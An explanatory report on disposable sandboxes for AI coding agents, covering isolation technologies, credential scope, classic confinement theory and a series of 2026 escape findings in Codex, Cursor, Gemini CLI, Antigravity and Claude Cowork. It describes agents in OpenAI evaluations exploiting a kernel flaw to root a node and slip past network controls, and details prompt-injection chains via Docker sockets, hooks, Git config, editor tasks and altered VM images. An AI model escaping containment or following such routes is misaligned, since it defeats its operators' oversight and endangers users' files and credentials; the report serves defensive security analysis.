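# Disposable workspaces for AI agents and the routes that lead out of them

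## What does a disposable workspace protect, and what does it leave within reach?

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a command line, a browser or a programming interface. A coding agent reads files, installs software packages, runs the code, looks at the errors and tries again. Few people want an agent to do this on a machine they care about, so companies that sell coding agents commonly run them in a disposable workspace, a computing environment that the system creates for one task and deletes afterwards. Some use a container, an isolated group of processes that shares the operating-system kernel of the computer it runs on. Others use a virtual machine, a simulated computer that has its own kernel and generally isolates the agent more strongly. The real computer underneath, with its user account and system software, is the host.

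OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Codex, describes a typical run. The system creates a container, copies in the customer's code, and runs a setup script, with internet access, that installs whatever the program depends on. The agent then works through a loop of commands, edits and checks, with the internet switched off by default. At the end it presents an answer and a list of the lines it changed. The customer can turn these changes into a pull request, a proposal to merge them into the shared code.

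Discarding the environment after use is a precaution that predates AI agents. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards agency, lists it as "non-persistence", which means starting a component in a known state and terminating it when the session ends or at regular intervals. The run begins clean, and an attacker who gets in can use that access only until the session ends. NIST also points out that nobody has to find out whether anything went wrong before cleaning up. This matters a good deal for agents, because deleting the forty packages an agent may have installed in an afternoon takes much less work than auditing them.

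To start faster, disposable workspaces often load a saved copy of an earlier setup, so any contamination in that copy carries over to each new workspace. OpenAI caches a container's state after setup for up to 12 hours, and on its Business and Enterprise plans, everyone with access to the environment shares that cache. Anthropic gives each Claude Code cloud session a fresh virtual machine, but it saves the disk after the setup script finishes and starts later sessions from that snapshot for roughly seven days.

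### Isolation, disposal and authority

People use the word "sandbox" for three properties that can fail separately. Isolation determines what the agent can touch during the run, disposal determines what remains afterward, and authority determines what outside systems will do at the agent's request. All three relate to the boundary between what the agent is meant to read or change and everything else.

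Isolation is rarely total, because an agent with no openings to the outside can do little work. One common opening is a mount, which is an outside folder or disk that is visible inside the workspace. Another is egress, the network traffic that leaves the workspace, which operators often restrict to an allowlist of permitted destinations. Anthropic says in its guide to sandboxing that any setup that allows egress can still leak data the agent can read, and that any setup that mounts the project folder as writable still lets the agent modify the code in it.

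Deleting a container also deletes the files stored inside it. Docker, the maker of widely used container software, demonstrates this with an example in which someone adds items to a to-do program, replaces its container with a new one and finds the list empty. Docker's software offers two ways to keep files after a container is removed. A volume is storage on the host that Docker manages and that outlives the container. A bind mount links the container directly to a folder on the host. By default, according to Docker's *Bind mounts*, processes in the container can create, change or delete files in that folder, including important system files if the folder contains them. Those changes remain after the container is removed. An operator can make the mount read-only, which stops the agent from changing the files but still lets it read them.

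So deleting the workspace undoes only the changes made inside it, and some of the agent's work has to leave the workspace to be useful. Mistral's *Sandbox environment*, which covers the company's cloud coding agent, explains that the copied repository, build products and temporary files disappear with the workspace, while the branch or pull request that the agent sent to GitHub, the code-hosting service, remains. That branch or pull request is what the customer wanted, but it is also a change to an outside system that deleting the workspace will not undo.

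Authority is the property people most often forget, perhaps because it isn't visible from inside the container. It usually rests on a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets its holder act on a service. A credential's scope is the set of actions it permits. Suppose an agent holds a key to a company's hosting account, and the scope covers both staging (the copy of the system used for testing) and production (the live system with real data). If the agent sends a request to delete the production database, the hosting service checks the key and deletes the database. Isolating the container doesn't prevent this, and disposing of the container afterwards doesn't bring the data back.

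Companies handle credentials differently. Mistral places a GitHub access token inside the workspace and tells customers to supply only test credentials or ones with the minimum permissions needed, and no production secrets. OpenAI gives the setup script any values the customer marks as secrets, then removes them before the agent starts. Ordinary environment variables, the named settings that programs read, stay for the whole task. Anthropic keeps the customer's GitHub credentials on its own servers, and a proxy (an intermediary that passes requests along) attaches them to requests after they leave the virtual machine. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* says the purpose is to keep the user safe from further harm even if the code in the workspace is compromised.

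That holds for theft of the credential but less well for its use, since an agent that never sees the token can still push code with the token's authority. According to Anthropic, the proxy refuses to delete branches and answers GitHub API requests only for repositories attached to the session. It doesn't limit which branches a push can update, so customers who want that limit have to set it on GitHub.

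Anthropic distinguishes permission modes from isolation. Permission modes determine whether an action runs and whether a person sees a prompt first, while isolation restricts what the action can reach once it runs. Approving a command therefore doesn't reduce the access granted by a key inside it.

### The confinement problem

Most of this worry is half a century old. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program, which he called a service, on the customer's own data. He assumed that ordinary access control worked, so the service could read only what the customer gave it. The remaining risk was that the service would leak that data to its owner. Unlike a wrong answer, a leak generally leaves the customer no evidence. The confinement problem is how to run a program so that it cannot transmit information to anyone except its caller.

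Lampson listed several ways a service could leak data. It might store the data and return it when the service's owner next calls. It might write to a permanent file in its owner's directory, or send a message to a process its owner controls. It might encode the data in the bill, which the owner has to receive. It might also vary its load on the machine, so that another program could read a message from the changes in the system's speed.

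One item on the list applies directly to disposable workspaces. A service creates a temporary file, which no reasonable system can forbid, and gives the service's owner access to it. The owner checks for the file at intervals and reads it before the service finishes and the system destroys it, so the data gets out even though the disposal works as intended.

Lampson's first requirement for a confined program was that it be "memoryless", keeping nothing within itself between calls. Deleting the workspace nearly achieves this. Lampson thought this requirement was easy to meet on most systems of his day, so he took it for granted and spent the rest of his note on other matters. Total isolation, under which a confined program calls no other program, would be sufficient for confinement, but he called it "quite impractical". He named the workable rule transitivity. If a confined program calls another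 program that the customer does not trust, the customer must confine that program too. Trusting a program means believing that it will not leak the data or help the confined program leak it.

Applied to agents, the rule covers every service the workspace can contact. A package proxy, cache or hosting service must be either trustworthy in that sense or confined itself, however strong the workspace's container is. The rule also helps only with channels someone has identified. Lampson sorted channels into storage that an unconfined program can read, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which were not intended for communication. He doubted that there was any rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

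His answer for the legitimate and covert channels was masking, which means letting the caller determine everything that goes into them. This can work for a bill, because the customer can calculate the correct amount from published prices. A coding agent's pull request is like the bill in that it has to reach someone, but masking suits it poorly, because a customer who could specify the exact contents of a repair in advance would not need an agent to write it. The customer can instead read the result before accepting it.

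### The confused deputy

Lampson's note is about information getting out. Agents can also change things outside the workspace. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) is the classic account of how a well-behaved program comes to do that. It tells what Hardy called "a nearly true story" about a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

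The compiler was stored in a system directory that also held the company's billing records. Its maintainers wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so they gave the compiler permission to write files in that directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the debugging file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the billing information was lost.

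The code that wrote the debugging output was correct at first and became wrong without any break-in, when somebody later granted the extra permission for an unrelated purpose. Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with both its own authority and its user's, and had no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file. A confused deputy is a program that someone else leads into misusing its own authority.

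Obvious patches failed. A check for the billing file's name would miss the other sensitive files in the directory. The company let programs switch between their two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy favoured capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file and nothing else in that directory. A user who wanted debugging output written somewhere would have to give the compiler a capability for that place, and a user who had no capability for the billing file could not pass one along.

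In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, technical director David C argues that a language model makes a worse deputy than a compiler. In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or a CV, so that the model follows them. A database can keep instructions and data apart, but a language model receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in distinction between them. He therefore calls such models "inherently confusable". He advises treating any tool the model can operate as if the attacker had direct access to it, and relying on fixed safeguards outside the model.

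This argument is based on how the models work and doesn't include a rate at which the confusion happens. David C writes only that there is "a good chance" the flaw will never have a proper fix. But the Tymshare story doesn't depend on a deputy that is unusually easy to confuse. An agent can do the same kind of damage without an attacker if it comes across a key while trying to finish its job and uses it.

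### The booking program

The rest of this report uses an invented example. A small company's booking program has started selling the same room twice, and a developer asks an agent to fix it. The agent works in a container on the developer's laptop, and the system deletes the container when the task ends.

The container holds a copy of the program's code, and a settings file in that copy contains a token for the company's hosting account. A colleague put it there some time ago so that staging would update itself, and no one has written down what else it permits. The container also mounts one folder from the laptop so that the developer can open the repaired files in an editor. The developer's account on the laptop holds hosting keys and a profile for the agent program (one user's stored settings, logins and history), but these are outside the shared folder.

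The agent installs packages through a proxy, which fetches them from public registries on the internet. To save time, the agent also uses a cache of downloaded and built components, which its vendor runs for all its customers. Each customer is a tenant of this shared service.

Everything the agent needs for the repair is inside the container or comes in through one of these connections. The boundary leaves a good deal on the other side:

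| Outside the boundary | Where it is | Nearest connection to the workspace |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's laptop, with its keys and profile | The host | The shared folder |
| The production database, with real bookings | The hosting company | The token in the code |
| The backups of that database | The same hosting account | The token in the code |
| The internet | Beyond the package proxy | The proxy |
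| Other users' runs | The vendor's other tenants | The shared cache |

A route is a chain of permissions, connections or trusted files through which activity in the workspace can read or change something outside it. Whether a connection in the right-hand column is part of one depends on details the developer probably hasn't checked: the token's scope, which programs on the laptop act on files in the shared folder, what the proxy will forward, and who may write to the cache. A team can look for routes before the agent starts. When the container is deleted after the task, the agent's half-finished edits and test data are deleted with it, but the shared folder, the hosting account and the cache stay as the run left them.

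## Does a container or virtual machine keep an agent away from the host?

A container or virtual machine usually keeps an agent away from the host, as long as nobody shares the host's resources with it. Containers and virtual machines are mature software, and breaking out of one generally requires a flaw in a specific component. Several findings researchers published in the summer of 2026 depended instead on something the host had made available inside the workspace, such as the host's disk or a service that accepted commands from the agent.

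### What each kind of isolation depends on

To open a file or send network traffic, a program must make a request, known as a system call, to the operating system's core, the kernel. The kernel checks whether the program's user has permission. Isolation technologies differ mainly in which kernel handles the agent's system calls and what the agent would reach if it got past that kernel.

Processes in a container run on the host's own kernel, which gives them a separate view of files, users and network connections. Operators often add seccomp, a Linux filter that blocks system calls the workload shouldn't need. But the kernel offers hundreds of system calls backed by a lot of code, and one exploitable bug in the part the container can reach may give the agent control of the host. A careless setting can do the same, such as starting the container in a "privileged" mode that removes most of the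 restrictions.

gVisor, which Google developed, places a second kernel in between. It runs as an ordinary program on the host, which is why people call it a user-space kernel. It handles most of the container's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the host's kernel. An attacker who finds a bug in gVisor gains control of that program, and normally needs a further bug in the host's kernel to get beyond it. The price is some speed and some compatibility, because gVisor doesn't reproduce every feature of Linux.

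A hypervisor is software that divides a real computer among virtual machines, and the system inside each one is called a guest. Programs in a guest make system calls to the guest's own kernel, so an attacker who becomes root, the all-powerful administrator account on Linux, controls only the guest. To reach the host, the attacker must exploit a flaw in the hypervisor or in the programs that simulate the disk, network card and other devices. A micro-VM works the same way but drops most of the simulated devices, so it starts faster and has less code to attack.

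| Technology | What answers the agent's system calls | What has to fail before the agent controls the host |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel | The host's kernel, or the container's settings |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | gVisor, a program on the host | gVisor, and then the host's kernel or the restrictions around gVisor |
| Virtual machine | The guest's kernel | The hypervisor or a simulated device |
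| Micro-VM | The guest's kernel | The hypervisor or one of a few simulated devices |

The right-hand column holds only if the operator has passed nothing of the host's into the workspace.

Anthropic isolates its agents in several ways. Its chatbot runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code, which works directly on a developer's machine, has a lighter sandbox in which the operating system restricts what the agent's processes can do. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine on the user's desktop. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the hypervisor, gVisor and seccomp have been dependable, and that the failures were in components Anthropic built around them. Anthropic is describing its own record here, though it also admits that its own code was the weak part.

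The stronger isolation of a virtual machine slows start-up and also prevents the host's security software from seeing inside it. Anthropic says corporate security teams asked why their monitoring tools couldn't inspect Cowork, and that the reason was the same isolation that contained the agent. Anthropic instead provides a log that administrators can collect afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

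### The step from a container to its node at OpenAI

On 19 July 2026, agents at OpenAI got out of a container by the route in the table's first row. The company was running internal cybersecurity evaluations, in which agents try to exploit vulnerable software, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents noticed that the host's Linux kernel had a recently published flaw, listed in the public CVE catalogue as CVE-2026-53362. They fetched an existing exploit, adapted it to the host and ran it.

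The exploit let them act outside a container belonging to Artifactory, the service that supplied the agents with software packages. It gave them root on the worker node, the machine that runs the containers, and from there they moved through the systems connected to it. The exploit used a known flaw in the node's kernel, which every container on the node depends on.

Ten days earlier, two agents had separately gained root access to the virtual machine that held their test container. The second then tried to reach the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls, which were outside the container, still blocked it. The agent later got around those controls through the package service.

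Deleting a container does not repair a node that an agent has taken over. OpenAI had to reinstall the nodes it knew were compromised and begin a full rebuild of the cluster, the group of machines they belonged to. It also required a micro-VM for all workloads in that research environment. The episode is good evidence that a capable agent can turn a published kernel flaw into control of the machine if it tries. But these agents had been told to break into things, so we can infer little from it about how often an agent repairing a program would try the same.

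### SharedRoot

Claude Cowork had the stronger kind of isolation, a virtual machine. Anthropic chose it because it doesn't expect office workers to judge whether a shell command is safe, and it wrote that such users need an "absolute and always-on" boundary. The agent works on the files in a folder that the user connects. According to Anthropic's engineering post, the virtual machine mounts the chosen workspace and a settings folder, and "nothing else on the host is visible".

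On 23 July 2026, Accomplish AI published a finding it named SharedRoot. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026), the company's researcher Oren Yomtov connected one folder to a new Cowork session on a Mac and sent one short message. The agent then read and wrote files across the Mac, well outside that folder, without a permission prompt. The files it could reach included SSH keys, which are used to log in to other computers, and credentials for cloud services.

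Accomplish AI found that the Mac's entire filesystem was mounted as writable inside Cowork's virtual machine, in a location that only the guest's root account could open. Each session ran under a new, disposable user account with few rights, behind a seccomp filter, and a background program with root rights gave it access to the connected folders. An ordinary session could therefore access only what the user had connected, with the guest's account permissions keeping it out of the rest of the disk.

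A flaw in the guest's Linux kernel, CVE-2026-46331, let the agent get around that check. The flaw is in code that edits network traffic, which Linux normally lets only administrators use. However, Linux can also let an ordinary user create a namespace, a private area in which that user holds some administrator powers, and Cowork's session was allowed to do so. Or Hiltch, co-founder of Accomplish AI, explained that the namespaces gave an ordinary user access to the vulnerable code but were not the exploit itself. By exploiting the flaw, the agent could become root in the guest and open the mount, with the same access to files as the person logged in to the Mac.

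The agent reached the Mac's files through a connection that the product itself had set up, not through a failure of the hypervisor. Because the whole disk was mounted, only a single Linux kernel separated the agent from the user's files, as in a container. The virtual machine still offered some extra protection, since the agent ended up with the powers of the desktop user and not those of the Mac's administrator, but the desktop user's files are the ones most people want to protect.

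Several conditions had to hold together. SOCRadar's *SharedRoot* (2026), an analysis by a security vendor, lists them:

- Cowork had to be running locally.
- The guest's kernel had to contain the flaw.
- The session had to be able to reach the vulnerable code.
- The host's files had to be mounted writable.

The chain also needed a trigger, such as a malicious instruction in a document that the agent reads. SOCRadar found no confirmed use of the chain in a real attack and notes that the researchers did not establish whether it works on Windows. It considers the broad mount the most important condition, because a guest root account with access to only one harmless folder can do much less damage.

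The coverage often cites about 500,000 affected users. This is Accomplish AI's own estimate of how many macOS users were running local Cowork sessions, so it measures exposure. The only confirmed escape is the researchers' test on their own Mac. OECD's *Claude Cowork AI Escapes Sandbox, Exposes Sensitive Mac Files*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, nevertheless classes the finding as a "realized security incident". The entry's text is labelled as AI-generated.

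The press also disagreed about whether the problem had been fixed. The Hacker News wrote that users were affected "prior to it being patched", but a few lines later said Anthropic had closed the report "without issuing a fix". 9to5Mac also referred to a patch but warned that some users remained at risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* referred to a time before the issue "was addressed", then reported no direct fix. TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* credited Anthropic with a partial mitigation.

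According to Techzine's *Claude Cowork escapes from virtual machine*, whose account best fits the others, Linux developers patched the kernel flaw in mid-June. Anthropic released no specific patch for Cowork, but its latest version runs sessions in the cloud by default, where there is no Mac disk to mount. People who choose to run it locally don't get that protection. Linux fixes also don't reach every system at once. SOCRadar reports that on 21 July Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, still listed several of its kernels as vulnerable or awaiting work. SOCRadar therefore advises local users to check which kernel the guest is running, because they can't determine this from the desktop application's version number.

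### Is a local sandbox a security boundary?

Anthropic closed Accomplish AI's report as "informative", a label companies use for submissions that are useful to know about but that they don't accept as vulnerabilities to fix. Mynavi News' *Anthropicの「Claude Cowork」、サンドボックスを突破しMacの機密情報にアクセス可能* (2026) reports that Anthropic did so because the chain relied on a flaw in Linux, not in Cowork, and adopting the Linux fix would resolve it. SOCRadar adds that Anthropic regarded the researchers' further suggestions as defence in depth, meaning useful extra layers behind the main one.

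This argument has some merit, because every virtual machine contains a kernel that other people maintain, and a company can't treat each Linux bug as a defect in its own product. Running the corrected kernel in the guest also stops this particular chain.

Yomtov answered that the next bug will reopen it. He said the part of Linux involved regularly has flaws of this kind, and at any moment a guest is probably exposed to one that is either unfixed or fixed upstream but not yet in the guest's image. He described users as "structurally one bug behind". Accomplish AI recommended mounting only the connected folders, or at least making the mount read-only, so that an agent that became root in the guest could change little through the mount.

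Anthropic had already had a similar argument with another firm, the security company Armadin, which reported in March 2026 that it could run commands as root in Cowork's sandbox on Windows. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) explains that Armadin could also get from the sandbox into the wider virtual machine and override the allowlist that limited its network traffic. According to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026), Anthropic replied four days later that the report did not qualify because the attacker would already need to be running code on the host.

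That is a fair reply to Armadin, at least for the host's files, because someone who can already run programs under the user's account can generally read the user's files without Cowork. The reply doesn't apply to SharedRoot, because that attack starts with code inside the virtual machine, and the virtual machine is there to contain such code.

Anthropic's descriptions of Cowork make the "informative" label harder to defend. Its engineering post says that Cowork has six main isolation mechanisms, two of which sit outside the guest's kernel and would still work if an agent became root. Anthropic deliberately kept the other four minimal because the outer layers provided the rest of the protection. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, a help page for corporate administrators, says that the hypervisor isolates the code Claude runs from the host's operating system. If Accomplish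 AI's account of the mount is right, the Mac's files were not safe from an agent with full control of the guest, though an administrator who read both documents would reasonably conclude that they were.

The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Anthropic is right that the bug is in Linux, but Cowork chose to put the host's whole disk behind the guest's kernel, and the researchers have the better case on that point. The broad mount presumably made it easier to connect new folders during a session, but it also made the promised protection of the host depend on the part of the system most exposed to the agent.

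Even a narrow mount needs care. Anthropic's engineering post warns about symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. If the software checks a path before following the link, a link inside an approved folder can lead to a file outside it.

### Services that act on the agent's behalf

An agent may not need to leave its workspace if it can send requests to a more powerful program outside it. One such program is Docker's daemon, a background program that creates and starts containers. It normally runs as root and accepts requests through a socket, a connection point that looks like a file. Any program that can use that socket can request a container with any of the host's folders mounted in it.

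This is a known risk, not a bug in Docker. AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026), a developer's post about a security update to a sandboxing tool, calls it a classic container security problem and cites Docker's own documentation, which says that only trusted users should control the daemon. The tool had been exposing the Docker socket by default. Since the update, users have to turn on Docker access themselves, and the tool gives an explicit warning.

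In *One Docker socket to rule them all*, Lisichkin (2026) found the same opening in three widely used coding agents on the Mac: OpenAI's Codex CLI, Cursor and Google's Gemini CLI. Lisichkin works for Pillar Security, which sells protection for such agents. All three use a lighter kind of sandbox, in which macOS restricts the agent's processes and lets them write only in the project folder and temporary directories. They deny everything by default and permit what the agent needs, which Lisichkin considers the right approach.

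The restrictions applied to the agent but not to Docker Desktop, the version of Docker for personal computers, which was already running. An agent that reached Docker's socket could have Docker start a container with broad privileges. That container could read and write the user's entire home directory, because Docker Desktop shares files between the Mac and the virtual machine in which it runs containers. Docker accessed those files with its own permissions, so the agent's own process never wrote outside its permitted folders.

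Unlike Hardy's compiler, the daemon wasn't led into misusing that authority. It was working as its makers intended.

The finding applied only when Docker Desktop was running and the user had given the agent network access, which was needed because macOS treats connecting to the socket as a network operation. Under those conditions, a hidden instruction in a file that the agent read during ordinary work could be enough to start the chain.

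Lisichkin sent nearly the same report to all three vendors, and they responded differently. Cursor rated the problem as high severity and shipped a fix, and he could no longer reproduce it afterward. OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended and paid him for the report, but marked it informational and declined to request a CVE number. It said a default session isn't exposed because, under its current permissions, a proxy denies access to such sockets unless the active settings explicitly allow them. The Gemini CLI team said its documentation already described the risk and it didn't consider this a bug.

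*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), Pillar's overview of its research, lists the issue as fixed and names Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI, but the advisory it cites is Cursor's. That entry isn't good evidence of a fix in Codex or Gemini CLI, so people using either would do better to check whether the agent can reach Docker on their own machine.

Besides Docker, the most familiar example, Cohen and colleagues name package managers, build daemons, phone emulators and local databases among the programs on a developer's computer that might do for an agent what its sandbox forbids. In their view, if a sandboxed agent can reach such a daemon, its limits depend on which requests the daemon accepts. Lisichkin recommends human review and stronger containment, including gVisor and proper containers. These measures would help against an agent that finds the Docker socket by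 itself, but not if the operator deliberately passed the socket into the container, as developers sometimes do so that a program inside can build and start other containers.

The developer with the booking program could easily do this. The repair might need a test database, and the simplest way to let the agent start one is to give its container access to Docker on the laptop. The shared folder would still contain only the program's files, but the agent could use one request to Docker to reach the hosting keys and its own profile, which the developer had carefully left outside that folder.

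### A fresh start from an altered image

An attacker can also tamper with the saved copy from which a workspace starts. For a virtual machine, this is a disk image, a file that holds its operating system and programs. *CVE-2026-7574*, published by the security group AHA! on 23 June 2026, describes how Claude Desktop, the application that contains Cowork, handled this file on the Mac.

Cowork checked the integrity of the virtual machine image when it downloaded the compressed file. It then unpacked the image into a location where any program running under the user's account could change it. At later starts, Cowork checked only that the image existed and that a small file beside it named the expected version. A program could therefore alter the operating system in the image without changing the version file, and Cowork would still start the machine.

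AHA! tested this by adding a harmless marker file to the image. The virtual machine started without an error or a new download, and the file was visible from the Cowork session. Such a change would last until an application update replaced the image. AHA! confirmed the flaw in versions from 1.1348.0 to 1.2278.0 and estimated its severity at 8.7 out of 10. NIST's *CVE-2026-7574 Detail* lists the same affected versions, and Rapid7 (2026), a security company, advises updating to a version later than 1.2278.0. AHA! says it told Anthropic on 3 May and received no response.

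An attacker had to be running code on the Mac already, so this was a way into the virtual machine rather than out of it. Anthropic's objection to Armadin's report would have some force here. The attacker gained persistent access to the virtual machine, where the host's security software could not detect them, and could reach whatever folders and session secrets later users of Cowork supplied. Ending one session and starting another would not remove that access.

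The flaw also matters if an agent escapes. An escape like SharedRoot gives code in the guest write access to the user's files, which in the affected versions included the disk image. In principle, an agent that escaped once could change the machine from which every later session would start. Checking a version marker can't confirm that the machine starts in a known state, as non-persistence requires. AHA! recommends checking a hash of the whole image (a short value that changes if the contents do) before every start and storing the image where ordinary programs can't write to it.

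## How can a file written in the workspace affect the host later?

Even if the container around the booking program has no flaws and gives the agent no access to Docker, the agent can still affect the laptop, because the developer will open the shared folder in an editor.

The agent writes a file where it has permission to write. The file then reaches the host through a shared folder or because somebody copies the results out. A program on the host reads the file as configuration and runs a command that the file specifies. None of this requires breaking out of the container. The command runs with the developer's rights because the developer's own software starts it, and this may happen weeks after the system has deleted the container.

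On 20 July 2026, Pillar Security published seven findings in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, Google's code editor with a built-in agent. In almost every case, according to Cohen and colleagues, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run, load or treat as safe. They group the causes into four failure modes:

- lists of forbidden operations that leave something out
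- project settings that work as code
- approval of commands by name
- powerful background programs, such as the Docker service discussed earlier

Another security company, Cymulate, had reported the same pattern in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI in April (Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind*). Cymulate sells simulated attacks, so like Pillar it has a commercial interest in the problem. But several of the flaws also have official advisories, which are a better source for the affected versions and the conditions for exploiting them.

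### Which programs trust which files

**Editor tasks.** VS Code, a widely used code editor, lets a project define tasks, such as starting a test server, and can run one as soon as someone opens the project's folder. The editor's task runner trusts the task file. Google's Antigravity, which is built on VS Code, has the same feature. In *A time bomb in .vscode*, Lisichkin (2026) used malicious instructions to make Antigravity's agent write such a task from inside its sandbox and then ask the user to restart the editor. The task ran on the host only after the user restarted the editor and reopened the project.

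**Hook settings.** A hook is a command that a program runs automatically at a set point, such as when an agent finishes its turn. In this route, the agent program itself trusts the settings file that defines the hook. According to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* (2026), versions of Cursor before 3.0.0 could run hook commands from a settings file in the workspace without dedicated approval. The file used the format of another product, Claude Code. Cohen (2026), in *The hook was already in the workspace*, argues that developers tend to treat support for another tool's format as routine and harmless, and forget to protect it as they protect their own.

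**Git configuration.** Git, which records versions of code, keeps its settings and hooks in a folder inside the project. MITRE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) describes a flaw in Cursor before version 2.5 that let a misled agent write to this folder. Git would then run the agent's commands outside the sandbox the next time something triggered them. The record listed no known exploitation as of 13 February 2026.

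**Language environments.** A Python project often has its own folder containing installed packages and an interpreter, the program that runs Python code. Code editors look for these folders and run each interpreter to check its version. NVD's *CVE-2026-73217 Detail* (2026) describes how an agent in Cursor's sandbox on a Mac could replace the interpreter with a malicious program, which Microsoft's Python extension would then run outside the sandbox. Cursor fixed this in version 3.1.2.

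**Build scripts and tools** compile, test or tidy the code, and the developer's build tool or editor runs them. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes how a Codex agent could alter the project's installed copy of Prettier, a code formatter. If the developer's editor runs that copy whenever a file is saved, saving any file would execute the agent's code outside the sandbox. OpenAI gives this as a reason to rely on the model's training as well as the sandbox.

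**Continuous-integration definitions.** A continuous-integration service automatically builds and tests code when someone submits a change, following a list of commands in the project. The service's runner runs those commands, usually on another computer, so a file the agent writes can affect machines beyond the laptop. If the service uses the list in the submitted branch, the agent's version runs before anyone has merged it. GitLab avoids this for the file that configures its own agents, which can include setup commands and permitted internet domains. It reads that file only from the project's default branch, so changes take effect after someone merges them.

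Even a strongly isolated workspace can affect the host if the two share files. Docker's sandboxes run each agent in a micro-VM, but by default they keep the project folder synchronised with the host. *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃*, an article on the Japanese technology site @IT, reports Docker's warning that Git hooks and build files can therefore still take effect on the host. Docker also offers a mode that gives the agent its own copy of the project.

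### Why blocking particular files keeps failing

Developers can forbid the agent to write dangerous files, but their list of those files may be incomplete. Antigravity's writing tools blocked changes to Git's folder and several sensitive editor settings files, but not to the task file. Pillar's other Antigravity finding had a similar cause at the operating system level. The sandbox allowed everything its rules did not forbid, and the rules did not cover some macOS features that could start programs outside the sandbox.

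Cursor fixed these problems over several releases. Version 2.5 protected Git's settings, but Pillar then got around the sandbox's path-based rules by having Git keep its data in a folder with a different name. Version 3.0.0 fixed that, along with the hook settings, and version 3.1.2 dealt with the Python interpreter.

A list of forbidden folder names wouldn't have worked for the interpreter. Lisichkin (2026), in *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it*, found that the Python extension recognises an environment by the files in it, whatever the folder's name. He confirmed this with folders named to look like cached data and build output, and the extension ran the planted program in both.

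An allowlist of writable places would be stricter, but Lisichkin doesn't think it would be enough. The agent has to write somewhere, and some program on the host may later run what it wrote. He wants editors to stop automatically running configuration that an agent has written. That seems to be the right place for the fix, but the editor would need to know who wrote each file. The file's recorded owner won't show this if the agent works under the developer's own account, as it often does.

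The Gemini CLI problems that Cymulate found had a different cause. When the program set up its sandbox, it mounted the user's own Gemini settings folder in the container and made it writable. These settings apply to every project, so a hook that an agent added while working on one project could run on the host the next time the user started Gemini CLI in any project. The folder also held the user's Google login token, which code in the container could read immediately.

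When a user asked for the sandbox on Windows, Gemini CLI searched for the container software in the project folder before the system's own folders. A file planted in the project folder under the right name would therefore run on the host before any container existed.

### How the vendors responded

Cursor fixed all four Pillar findings that affected it. Anthropic fixed Cymulate's finding in Claude Code 16 days after the report. Google had neither fixed the Gemini CLI flaws nor announced a decision when Cymulate published its study, 90 days after reporting them.

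Google accepted Pillar's two Antigravity reports as valid and called them "of exceptional quality", but downgraded both because it judged the flaws difficult to exploit. For one, it said an attacker would need social engineering or a user who trusted a repository containing hidden instructions. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, which cites the news site Neowin, Google did not patch either flaw.

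Google has a point that the attack takes several steps. The attacker has to get text in front of the agent, the model has to obey it, and in the task-file case the user has to reopen the project. But agents routinely read unfamiliar code, and people often restart their editors. GitHub scored the Cursor hook flaw 8.5 out of 10 and classed the attack as low in complexity, needing only passive involvement from the user. That flaw didn't depend on a restart, so a somewhat lower rating for Antigravity's task file would be reasonable, but the extra step doesn't seem a good reason to leave it unpatched.

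Cymulate reported that the file-writing tool in OpenAI's Codex could create a Codex settings folder in a project that lacked one. The new settings could switch the sandbox off, or leave it on and name a command that Codex would run outside it after each turn. OpenAI closed the report as informational, saying that prompt injection was out of scope and that changing those settings required the user's approval. Kalendarov and colleagues replied that prompt injection was only the way the attack was delivered, and that no approval prompt appeared when the folder was missing. They say OpenAI never answered.

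Yet OpenAI fixed a flaw that Pillar had found, and paid for the report, even though that attack also began with prompt injection. OpenAI now says that the default Codex settings keep Git's folder and Codex's own settings folder read-only. If that protection also covers a folder that doesn't exist yet, it closes the route that Cymulate described. OpenAI already knew of the general risk, because *CVE-2025-61260* (Mill and Vanunu, 2025) had reported a flaw in how Codex CLI handled configuration supplied by a project.

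### Approving a command by its name

The Pillar finding that OpenAI paid for was about a built-in list of commands that Codex ran outside the sandbox without the user's approval because they were listed as safe. One was a Git command that displays a past change. *GitPwned* (Fogel, 2026) showed that this command can also save its output to a file, and that an attacker could control both the content and the destination. The agent could use it to overwrite Git's settings, and Git would then run the attacker's program the next time someone asked to see the current changes.

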